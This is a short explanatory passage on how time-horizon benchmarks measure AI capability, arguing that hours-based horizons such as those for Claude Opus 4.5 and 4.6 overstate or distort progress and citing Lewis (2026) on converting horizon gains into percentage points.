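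Most of the evidence suggests that these measures misstate the level of AI performance. Agents that pass tests still produce code that maintainers reject or later have to fix, and a time horizon based on how long contractors take overstates what an agent can do when measured in an expert's working hours. Such errors matter less in hiring, where an employer mainly needs to know which applicant is better. They matter more for time horizons, which are given in hours and so are easily read as the amount of work an AI system can take over.

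Measuring capability in units of time also makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier progress combined. But Lewis also calculates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points on METR's tasks, so the same gain is only about 8 percentage points.

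Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would look exponential when measured in hours. He accepts that hours may still be the better unit for economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour. A horizon is also an estimate from a fitted curve, so it can fall even when a model does better. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes makes the curve steeper and lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter.
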